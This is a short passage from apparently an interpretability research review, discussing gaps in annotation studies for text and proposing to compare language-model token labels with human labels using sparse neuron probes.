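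The findings on annotation are harder to apply to text. The crowd study of image explanations corrected for raters' mistakes, and Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much explanations change between two human-labelled collections. The text studies here do neither. Specialised text is another gap, since Feldhus and Kopf note that most work uses general web text in English. A language model that labels everyday words correctly may do worse on legal or medical terms, where human annotators would also cost the most.

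Gurnee and colleagues' datasets would make a direct comparison fairly easy. A researcher could have a language model label the same tokens, run the same sparse probes with both sets of labels, and check whether the probes select the same neurons.
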